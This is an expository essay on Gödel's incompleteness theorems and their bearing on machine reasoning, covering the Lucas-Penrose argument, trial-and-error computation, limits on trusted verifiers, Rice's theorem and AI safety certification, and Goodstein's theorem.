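# Gödelian Incompleteness and the Formal Foundations of AI Reasoning: Is ZFC, or Anything Stronger, Enough?

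## What do Gödel's theorems say about a formal system?

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic, published by the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel in 1931, about the limits of proof from a fixed set of axioms. Roughly, the first theorem is that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions open if a computer could check the proofs. The second is that no such set of axioms is enough to prove its own consistency.

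In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed to write all of mathematics as axioms and rules, and then to prove by elementary means that no contradiction could follow from them. He also assumed that the axioms of arithmetic settle every arithmetical question, and, as Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, he asked for a proof of this. The assumption was reasonable, because two existing systems, the *Principia Mathematica* of Whitehead and Russell and the set theory of Zermelo and Fraenkel, already covered every method of proof then in use, as Gödel observes at the start of *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*. Yet both systems leave some fairly simple questions about whole numbers undecided.

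### Axioms, and what one wants from them

A theory, or formal system, is a set of axioms together with rules of inference, specified so exactly that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, for the successor S(x) of a number x (the next number), for addition and multiplication, and for logical words such as "not" and "for every". Among its axioms are these:

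- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- If S(x) = S(y), then x = y.
- x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y).
- If 0 has a property, and S(x) has it whenever x has it, then every number has it.

The last line is the principle of induction. It stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each property that a formula of the language can express, but a program can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

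ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is the usual foundation for mathematics as a whole. It deals only with sets. Under one axiom, two sets are equal when they have the same members. Other axioms guarantee that certain sets exist, including a set containing any two given sets, the set of all subsets of a given set, and at least one infinite set. The axiom of choice adds that, for any family of non-empty sets with no members in common, some set contains exactly one member of each. ZFC codes numbers as sets, with the empty set as 0, the set whose only member is 0 as 1, and the set containing 0 and 1 as 2. PA's axioms can then be proved as theorems about sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes ZFC as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

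A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for arithmetic means true of the standard natural numbers, the ones reached by counting. It is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation. A sentence is independent of a theory T if T proves neither it nor its negation.

A theory can have some of these properties without the others. A theory whose only axiom is S(0) = 0 is consistent, because it has no other axiom to conflict with, but it is not sound. PA without induction is sound but incomplete, because it neither proves nor refutes that x + y = y + x for all numbers. An inconsistent theory is complete but useless, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

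### The two theorems

Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms a program can recognise, and which contains enough arithmetic. Then:

- (First theorem) some sentence in the language of T is independent of T;
- (Second theorem) T does not prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence expressing that T is consistent.

The condition about programs is essential. If we took every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting system would be sound and complete, but no program could recognise its axioms, so nobody could check a proof. "Enough arithmetic" is not much. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no induction, is enough for the first theorem, and the standard proofs of the second need a little induction as well. T need not be about numbers, as long as this much arithmetic can be translated into its language, as it can for ZFC. Gödel's own proof of the first theorem needed an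 assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

### A proof from the halting problem

The quickest way to the first theorem starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever. A few years after Gödel's paper, Alan Turing published a proof that no program answers this correctly in every case. Suppose that one did, and call it H. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If p does stop, D enters an endless loop; if p runs forever, D stops. When given its own text, D stops exactly if it does not stop, so H cannot exist.

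Suppose next that T is both sound and complete, and that its language can describe programs. We could then determine whether any program M halts by going through all possible texts in order of length until we found a proof in T that M halts or a proof in T that M never halts. We would always find one because T is complete, and its conclusion would be true because T is sound. This procedure would solve the halting problem, so no such T exists. Peters and Kirst, in *Strong, Synthetic, and Computational Proofs of Gödel’s First Incompleteness Theorem*, credit the computational approach to the logician Stephen Kleene.

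The argument assumes soundness, but the theorem requires only consistency. We can close most of that gap by distinguishing two kinds of sentence. A Π1 sentence states that every natural number passes some mechanical check, so a single counterexample would refute it. The negation of a Π1 sentence is a Σ1 sentence, which states that some number has a given mechanically checkable property. "M halts" is Σ1 because a halting run has a finite record that we can code as a number and check, and "M never halts" is Π1 because it is the negation of "M halts".

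Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is another Π1 sentence. It states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 100 is the sum of 3 and 97. A program can check any particular even number by trying all the pairs. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, and Explaining Science (2019), a blog whose page on the conjecture was updated in November 2026, still lists it as unproved. Con(T) is also Π1, because it amounts to the statement that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1.

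If a Σ1 sentence is true, T proves it, because some number has the required property and a finite calculation can verify this. T therefore refutes every false Π1 sentence, so any Π1 sentence independent of T must be true. If T is consistent, it also never proves a false Π1 sentence, since it would then both prove and refute that sentence. Anyone who showed that PA does not refute Goldbach's conjecture would have shown that the conjecture is true.

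*Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) uses this to sharpen the argument. Given a program M, run M while searching for a proof in T that M never halts. If M halts, the answer "halts" is correct. If the search finds a proof, T's consistency is enough to make the answer "never halts" correct. This method cannot give an answer for every M, because it would then solve the halting problem. So some program runs forever, but T does not prove that it does. T could prove that this program halts only by proving a false Σ1 sentence.

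### The sentence G, and why the second theorem follows

In his own proof, Gödel coded formulas as numbers. He assigned 1 to the symbol 0, 3 to the successor symbol S, and other numbers to the remaining symbols, then used these numbers as exponents of successive primes. The expression S0, his numeral for 1, gets the number 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they get numbers in the same way. The relation between a proof and the formula it proves then becomes a relation between two numbers, which a formula of arithmetic can express. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, introducing a 1962 translation of Gödel's paper, compared the method to Descartes' use of coordinates to turn geometry into algebra.

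Write Prov(n) for the formula "some number codes a proof in T of the sentence with number n", and ⌜A⌝ for the number of a sentence A. For any property of numbers that a formula can express, there is a mechanical way to construct a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own number has that property. Logicians call this diagonalisation. Applied to the property of not being provable in T, it produces a sentence G for which

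T proves: G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

People often read G as "I am not provable in T". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution with this reading, because the construction guarantees only that G and the statement that G is not provable in T have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing.

Suppose T proves G. T can verify that proof, so T also proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, T then proves not-G, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove G.

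Suppose instead that T proves not-G. Then T proves that G has a proof, although it has none. This false Σ1 theorem need not lead to a contradiction, so Gödel needed his extra assumption to rule it out. Rosser used a different sentence, R, which Aaronson states in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* as "For every proof of this sentence in F, there's a shorter disproof", where F is the theory. If T proves R, we can search the finitely many shorter texts for a disproof. If there is one, T proves both R and not-R. If there is none, T can verify this and so refute R. A proof of not-R also leads to a contradiction, by a similar search. Consistency alone therefore ensures that T proves neither R nor not-R.

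The second theorem follows from the first half of the argument about G, which shows that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. That reasoning is about finite strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so a theory with a little induction can reproduce it. T therefore proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, so a consistent T does not prove Con(T). Gödel only sketched this argument; Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939. The result also depends on expressing consistency in the natural way. Rosser's modified notion of proof can be used to build a formula that holds exactly when T is consistent and that T does prove, but it is doubtful that such a formula really expresses consistency.

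Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory, even though the new axiom falsely states that PA is inconsistent. Any structure that satisfies this theory must contain extra, "nonstandard" numbers. Aaronson calls such theories "self-hating". They are the standard example showing that consistency is much weaker than soundness, even for a theory that includes all of PA. A theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955 similarly limits what T can prove about its own soundness. T proves "if T proves A, then A" only for sentences A that it already proves.

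### Truth is not definable from within

The language of arithmetic can define provability in T but not arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula True(x) of that language holds of exactly the Gödel numbers of the true arithmetical sentences. Likewise, no language that can express this much arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If True(x) existed, diagonalisation would yield a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝), so L would be true exactly if it were not true, as in the liar paradox.

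Gödel seems to have arrived at incompleteness in 1930 by comparing provability with truth, while trying to advance Hilbert's programme. If provability is definable in arithmetic and truth is not, the provable sentences cannot be exactly the true ones, so a sound theory cannot prove every truth. A richer language can define truth for a poorer one, as the language of set theory does for arithmetic. But a theory's soundness cannot be expressed in a single sentence of its own language.

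### What the theorems do not say

Gödel's first theorem applies to some systems with infinitely many axioms, such as PA, but not to every formal system of mathematics. Tarski found a complete theory of addition and multiplication for the real numbers, to which the theorem does not apply because the whole numbers cannot be defined in its language. Wolchover's 2026 essay *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* introduces the theorem as showing that no formal system of mathematics, no finite set of axioms, can ever be complete. This description is too broad because it covers every formal system, and too narrow because it mentions only finite sets of axioms.

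A sentence is independent only relative to a particular theory, so the theorem does not show that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense. If Con(T) is added to T as an axiom, the new theory proves G, but it has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does every further consistent extension whose axioms a program can recognise. Gödel remarked in a footnote that his undecided sentences become decidable in suitable higher systems. The logician Rachael Alvir, whom Wolchover interviewed, thinks the theorems alone give no reason to believe that any mathematical question lacks an answer in every acceptable system. That seems right as a matter of logic, but it is less comforting in practice, because a proof that goes beyond ZFC needs a new axiom, and somebody has to judge whether to accept it.

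The second theorem does not make the consistency of PA doubtful either. ZFC proves Con(PA), and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a form of induction that PA cannot prove. A proof of Con(T) inside T would be poor evidence that T is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

The word "undecidable" is confusing because logicians use it in two senses. A single sentence is undecidable if it is independent of some theory. Logicians also call a class of questions undecidable, or more clearly "algorithmically undecidable", when no one program answers all of them correctly. The halting problem is algorithmically undecidable, and so, as Trevisan (2015) points out in *Notes on Unprovable Statements*, is the question of which sentences have proofs in a sufficiently expressive theory. A single sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture cannot be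 algorithmically undecidable, because either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

These limits plausibly apply to a computer program that reasons from axioms, but the theorems alone do not show whether they must, or whether a theory weaker or stronger than ZFC would help. It is also unclear how far such a program could trust its own proofs, since it cannot in general prove them sound, and what it should believe about a sentence that its axioms do not settle.

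## Does a machine that reasons inherit the limits of a formal system?

Gödel's theorems are about theories, and a computer is not a theory, so we need some way of getting from one to the other. The best-known attempt is part of an argument that no computer could do everything a human mind can do. It comes from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and, in later versions, from the physicist Roger Penrose. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows:

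1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. We can write these down as rules of inference and axioms, so the arithmetical sentences that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some theory F.
2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
3. We can see that G is true.
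4. We can therefore do something that this machine cannot do, so we are not this machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone might propose, so we are not machines at all.

Lucas argues that adding G to the machine's axioms would not remove the limit, and neither would programming the machine to construct Gödel sentences and add them forever. A finite rule would still generate all the additions, so the result would be another theory with a Gödel sentence of its own. Random choices make no difference either, as long as the machine chooses only among valid steps.

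Turing had already discussed an objection of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In the passage that Lucas quotes, Turing replies that people make mistakes too, and that someone who outdoes one machine has outdone only that one, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas answers that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, and that a single difference is enough. This answers Turing's second point but not his first, because if people are fallible, it is not obvious that they can see that G is true.

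### Do we know that G is true?

Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Hilary Putnam in 1960 and reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail. The machine can also prove the conditional, because F proves Con(F) → G. We could do better than the machine only if we knew that F is consistent.

We know, or at least have good reason to believe, that some theories are consistent. ZFC proves Con(PA), for example. But Lucas's conclusion is about a machine that can prove everything we can prove. Its theory would already include all our arguments, including those we use to show that PA is consistent, so we would have no further argument to show that this larger theory is consistent.

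Experts are not especially good at judging consistency either. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to a system Church had designed. Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved the system inconsistent. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be contradictory.

In a later retrospective, also called *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas explains why he did not argue from Turing's theorem about the halting problem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He chose Gödel's theorem because it shows that G is true as well as unprovable, but G is true only if the system is consistent.

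Putnam had also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replies that our inconsistencies are mistakes, which we withdraw when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. He considers a machine that rejects the longer proof when it has proved both a sentence and its negation, but dismisses this as arbitrary and irrational. It may well be a bad way to reason, but Lucas needs to show that our own reasoning contains no contradiction, including any that nobody has found. He admits that we can never be completely certain of this. He says that we must assume our own consistency for thought to be possible, and that informal arguments can support the assumption. But we might have to assume this and still be wrong. A machine can also print "I am consistent" as an unproved assumption. If an informal conviction is enough for us to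 count as seeing that G is true, it is unclear why the machine should need a proof.

Penrose defended a version close to Lucas's in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem, and a rather different one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the 1994 argument in a form that follows the philosopher David Chalmers:

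1. Suppose that some theory F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F together with the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ does not prove this sentence.
5. But given the supposition, F′ captures what I can work out, so F′ does prove it. This is a contradiction, so no theory captures my reasoning.

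The argument depends on my knowing that I am sound, which is a stronger claim than knowing that I am consistent. Chalmers argues that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points to a mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published the proof in 1879, and nobody showed it was wrong until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only the results they regard as "unassailably" true need to be sound. McDermott finds this too vague, since presumably many who accepted Kempe's proof would have called it unassailable at the time.

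Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in 1967. He argued that Gödel's theorems don't rule out that a person may be a machine, but a person who is one cannot find out which one. The theory that describes the person's reasoning might be too complicated for that person to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help work out the theory's Gödel sentence. They could, because constructing the sentence is mechanical once the axioms are known. But they would also have to establish that the theory is consistent, and writing down the sentence does not help with that.

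Lucas's argument can also be turned on Lucas himself. Whiteley's *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) compares his reasoning to a "logical conjuring-trick" and responds with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it. If Lucas asserts the sentence, he is inconsistent. If he cannot consistently assert it, it is true, and everyone else can say so. It would be odd to conclude from this that everyone else has a different kind of mind from Lucas.

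### Gödel's own conclusion

In his 1951 Gibbs lecture, first published in 1995, Gödel argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems, or both. A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = 3 has none. Gödel called a problem absolutely unsolvable if no proof the human mind can conceive would settle it.

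To see why, suppose that the arithmetical sentences humans could ever prove, given unlimited time, are exactly the theorems of some sound theory F. Then Con(F) is a true Π1 sentence that no human could prove. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 lets us translate any Π1 sentence into the statement that a particular Diophantine equation has no solutions. So some Diophantine equation has no solutions, but no human could ever prove that it has none. If there is no such theory F, then no machine produces exactly the arithmetic that humans can prove.

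Gödel recognised that his theorems are compatible with either possibility. He believed the mind surpasses every machine, because he thought human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. This is a philosophical conviction, and the history of mathematics does not obviously support it. The disjunction also applies only to an idealised mind that never proves anything false.

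### A machine's program, its assertions and its theory

When Lucas moves from machines to theories, he conflates the program a machine runs, the set of sentences it would ever assert, and the theory it accepts.

We can describe any program with a theory whose theorems state what the machine does at each step. This theory is consistent whatever the machine prints, because printing "0 = 1" does not put the machine in two states at once. If the theory contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorems apply to it and limit what it can prove about the machine's future behaviour. But the theorems of this theory are not the same as the arithmetical statements the machine prints. Lucas is right that we can write out any computation as a derivation, but the rules of that derivation need not be valid rules of arithmetic.

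Suppose we leave the machine running forever, with no outside input, and collect every arithmetical sentence it asserts. We can list these sentences mechanically by simulating the machine, so Gödel's first theorem applies to the theory that has them as axioms, provided that the theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic. In that case, there is a true Π1 sentence that the machine never asserts. If its assertions are inconsistent, the theorem does not apply, and the machine might assert the Gödel sentence G, its negation, or both. Even then, the undecidability of the halting problem implies that no machine can assert every true Π1 sentence without also asserting some false ones.

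Here, a machine accepts a theory if it treats a proof in that theory as settling a question. A program that searches for proofs in ZFC accepts ZFC, and Gödel's theorems apply to ZFC. But the program's assertions may differ from ZFC's theorems. It will run out of time or memory before it reaches most theorems, a bug might make it assert something that ZFC refutes, and its user might switch it to a stronger theory. If ZFC is consistent, the program will never find a proof of Con(ZFC) in ZFC, but it can still print Con(ZFC) as a conjecture.

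A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution. What it asserts depends on the prompt and on chance, and across all possible prompts it will assert many sentences along with their negations. Its assertions taken together are therefore inconsistent, so Gödel's theorems do not prevent it from asserting any particular sentence. It can state that ZFC is consistent, and that statement may well be true. It also does not clearly accept any single theory, since it can write proofs in PA, ZFC or something stronger, depending on what a user asks for.

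The limits apply again once we want a guarantee that the model's answers are correct. Suppose we keep only the sentences for which the model supplies a ZFC proof that a checking program accepts. This removes the model's mistakes, but every sentence we keep is a theorem of ZFC, so Con(ZFC) is not among them (unless ZFC is inconsistent). No program can pass every true Π1 sentence and block every false one, so a cleverer filter that blocked all the false ones would still miss some true ones. Turing made much the same point in a 1947 lecture, saying that the theorems come close to showing that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent, but that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no pretence of being infallible.

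### Machines that may change their answers

Lucas claims that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's results. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested that a machine could provisionally add unproved sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture, to its axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replies that such a machine still follows definite rules, so we can construct a Gödel sentence for it as for any other, but this reply is wrong, or at least incomplete.

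In 1965 Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently studied what a machine can compute if it is allowed to change its answer. A trial-and-error machine may revise its answer to a question any finite number of times, and the answer that counts is the one it never revises. Given a Π1 sentence, such a machine can print "true", then check 0, 1, 2 and so on, and print "false" if it finds a counterexample. It revises its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct. For Con(T), this means printing "consistent" and then searching through the proofs in T for a contradiction. Similarly, the machine can solve the halting problem in the limit by printing "runs forever" and changing this to "halts" if the program stops.

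The drawback is that the machine cannot, in general, signal when its answer is final. If it could always do this correctly, we could wait for the signal and read off the answer, and we would have an ordinary program that solves the halting problem. When the Π1 sentence is true, the machine prints "true" and goes on checking forever. Even after a million years, its output is the same as for a false sentence whose smallest counterexample is too large to have been reached.

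Rogers's machine shows that this freedom matters. The machine starts with PA and goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. It accepts each sentence until it finds that the sentence contradicts PA and the earlier sentences it has accepted, and whenever it drops one, it reconsiders the later ones. If PA is consistent, the sentences that the machine accepts and never drops form a consistent and complete theory. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because no program can list the theory's axioms. A program can list the sentences that the machine accepts at some point, but not the ones it will keep.

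Lucas also worries that a machine like this might accept not-G instead of G, and here he is right. If the negation of Con(PA) comes early in the order, the machine accepts it and never drops it, because no contradiction follows. The result is a complete but false theory. A machine can avoid this for Π1 sentences by looking for counterexamples instead of contradictions, as described above.

Even trial and error fails beyond Π1 sentences. For example, no trial-and-error machine is eventually right, for every program, about whether that program stops on every input. If some machine L were, we could write a program D that, given a number n, looks for a stage later than n at which L's current answer about D is "no", and stops when it finds one. (A program can refer to its own text, by a construction similar to diagonalisation.) If L settles on "yes", D runs forever on every large enough n. If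 L settles on "no", D always finds a later "no" and stops, so L is wrong in both cases.

In the long run, a reasoner that revises its beliefs can be right about the consistency of every theory, which is impossible for a reasoner that asserts only the theorems of one consistent theory. Lucas describes mathematicians as trying out axioms and rules and rejecting them if they lead to contradictions, which sounds much like trial and error. But at any particular time, the best support such a reasoner can offer for Con(ZFC) is that nobody has found a contradiction so far. It could attach a probability to its guess, though it is not obvious how it should choose the number.

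### Can a trusted system match the people who trust it?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, give a newer argument that seems to separate people from machines. The paper appeared at the 2026 FORC conference. It considers systems that may answer a question or abstain, and uses these definitions:

- A system is accurate if, on every question, it either answers correctly or abstains.
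- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. It does not matter why they assume this.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can also solve it with some probability above zero.

The theorem is that an accurate system that people trust cannot have human-level reasoning. It holds for several tasks, starting with program verification. Call a program well-behaved if it stops on every input. A system A reads a program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, where A always gives an answer and uses no randomness, Panigrahy and Sharan consider this program:

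```
Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

1. If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever, so A is wrong.
2. If A answers "not well-behaved", the program returns 0 and stops, so A is wrong again.
3. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and then the program stops.
4. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved. A cannot give that answer.

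Trust is not really necessary in this simple case. Since A always gives an answer, anyone with enough time can run the program and watch it stop. Even A can report that it stops if we add a redundant line to make a second program, which still uses A's answer about the original text. The two programs do the same thing, but A can call the second one "well-behaved" without making that answer wrong.

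The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. Its Gödel_program takes a program P and a text T, and checks whether T is a valid record of A examining P and concluding that P is well-behaved. If not, it stops at once. Otherwise, it runs P on the pair (P, T), provided that P accepts such pairs, and returns the result with "Not" in front. If A is accurate, every program it certifies stops, so Gödel_program stops on every input. Now suppose that some T records A certifying Gödel_program itself. Given its own text and this T, Gödel_program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front. No output satisfies this, so the program never stops, and A was wrong to certify it. An accurate A therefore never certifies Gödel_program, whatever random choices it makes.

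The conclusion covers infinitely many inputs, so nobody can check them all by running the program. People reach it only by trusting that A's certificates are correct.

The argument also works for finite problems. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A to determine whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A answers no, the program stops. Otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A cannot answer no much before T steps have passed, because the program would then stop within the limit and the answer would be false. But someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program does not stop within T steps. The same construction gives a question about whether one point in a finite graph can be reached from another, and A needs almost as many steps to answer it as the graph has points.

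One might hope to avoid the result by asking for reasonable probabilities instead of certainty. The version for calibrated systems requires that, if A answers "halts" about a program with probability p above zero, the program really does halt with a probability within 0.25 of p, and similarly for "does not halt". The new program runs A on the program's own text many times to estimate whether p is above or below one half. If p seems to be above one half, it loops forever, and if p seems to be below, it stops. There are four cases:

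- If p is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the test is unlikely ever to finish, and the program halts with probability at most 0.1.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99.
- If p is 0, the program also halts with probability at least 0.99.

A is off by more than 0.25 in every case except the last, so a calibrated A never answers "halts" about a program that almost certainly halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains, although under their definition it could still answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time. Calibration usually concerns averages. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. The theorem has the much stricter requirement that A be nearly right about each program, so it does not apply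 to a system that is calibrated only on average.

The proofs are convincing for these definitions, but people who trust A have an advantage because they start with the premise that A is accurate, which A lacks. A new system A′ that assumes A is accurate can certify the Gödel_program for A. As Panigrahy and Sharan point out, A′ has a Gödel_program of its own. But to solve that one, people have to assume that A′ is accurate, which is again a premise the system lacks.

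The other way is to let A assume its own accuracy. In the simple case, A then follows the numbered steps above and answers that Gödel_program is well-behaved. That answer makes the program loop forever, so the assumption becomes false. Similarly, if we add to a theory an axiom stating that the enlarged theory is consistent, the enlarged theory is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem.

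We can also put a person in A's place by turning Whiteley's sentence into a program. The program asks Alice whether it will stop. If she types "yes", it loops forever, and if she types anything else, or nothing for an hour, it stops. If Alice is accurate, she cannot type "yes". Bob trusts her, so he can work out that the program will stop, and so can an AI system that trusts her. By the standard of the theorem, Alice does not have human-level reasoning, because Bob can solve a problem that she cannot.

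Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that people can solve some problems that an accurate, trusted system cannot, not that human reasoning is strictly superior. That is true, but the difference is between the reasoner whose answer the program uses and everyone else, and it has little to do with who is human. The theorem still matters in practice, because a verifier that its users rightly trust has to abstain on some programs that call it. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such calls may not be far-fetched for general-purpose systems.

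### Can anyone certify that an AI system is safe?

The same trick works for safety. If a program calls A on its own text and does something harmful whenever A answers "harmless", an accurate A cannot give that answer. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others do not, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

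For safety, the proof is short. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything counts as safe, and let B be a program that is not safe. Given any program p and input w, write a new program that first runs p on w and then, if p stops, behaves like B. The new program is unsafe exactly if p stops on w, so a perfect test for safety would solve the halting problem. (If a program that outputs nothing counts as unsafe, use a safe program in place of B.)

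Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues from this and related theorems that "verifiably safe AGI" is impossible in principle, because general intelligence and certifiable safety conflict. He extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code. Under certain conditions on the rewriting, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will be safe if and only if the present one is. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that adding AI supervisors does not help, because they would need supervisors too.

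Rice's theorem is about a test that works for all programs. The designer of an AI system needs a proof about only one system, and can choose to build one that has a proof. A program that prints "yes" or "no" and then stops is easy to verify, even though no general method can verify every program that does the same thing. The designer can reject any design that lacks a proof. This means rejecting some safe designs, which may be wasteful but is not dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that we can check a single fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, although the search may take far too long. He also discusses proof-carrying code, where a system must attach a proof of safety before it acts and a simple program checks the proof. He objects that the system would be unable to take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

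The conclusion about systems that rewrite themselves does not follow either. A question can be algorithmically undecidable for programs in general and still be easy to answer for the versions that one system goes through. Suppose a system adopts a new version only after finding a proof that it is safe. If the proofs are in a sound theory, a safe version never leads to an unsafe one. The theorem about rewriting does not apply here, because it assumes that at least one safe program would turn itself into an unsafe one.

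Such proofs are still not easy to find. Someone would have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof, then prove something useful about a system that may have billions of parameters and interacts with a world that nobody can fully describe. These obstacles are serious, but they do not come from Rice's theorem.

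## Which questions does ZFC leave undecided?

Gödel constructed his sentence G to prove his theorem, and mathematicians had no other reason to ask whether it is true. If ZFC left only such sentences undecided, a program that looks for proofs in ZFC would lose very little. But ZFC also fails to settle the continuum hypothesis, a simple claim about how many real numbers there are. It is less clear how often ZFC leaves questions about whole numbers, finite graphs or computer programs undecided.

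### True statements that PA cannot prove

Logicians have found good examples for PA, which is much weaker than ZFC. One is a theorem Reuben Goodstein published in 1944 about sequences of whole numbers. To build such a sequence, choose a starting number and write it as a sum of powers of 2. Write the exponents the same way, then their exponents, until no number larger than 2 is left. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result the same way with powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and carry on.

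If we start from 3, which is 2 + 1 in base 2, the next number is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. In base 3 this is just 3, so the next number is 4 − 1 = 3. This is smaller than the new base, 4, so there is nothing left to replace, and each later step only subtracts 1. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The sequence that starts from 4 looks very different:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
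|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence reaches 0. This one does so after more than 10^121,000,000 steps.

The last column shows why. The ordinals continue the natural numbers past infinity: ω comes after all the natural numbers, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Replacing the base with ω turns each number in the sequence into an ordinal. Changing the base doesn't change this ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever (every ordinal below ω, for example, is a finite number), so the original sequence must end, and it can only end at 0.

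ZFC proves all of this. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the theorem. The argument about ordinals uses much the same induction as Gentzen's proof of Con(PA), and PA together with Goodstein's theorem proves Con(PA), so by the second incompleteness theorem PA alone cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Although PA cannot prove the general statement, it does prove that the sequence from 4, or from any other particular number, reaches 0, because a finite calculation is enough.

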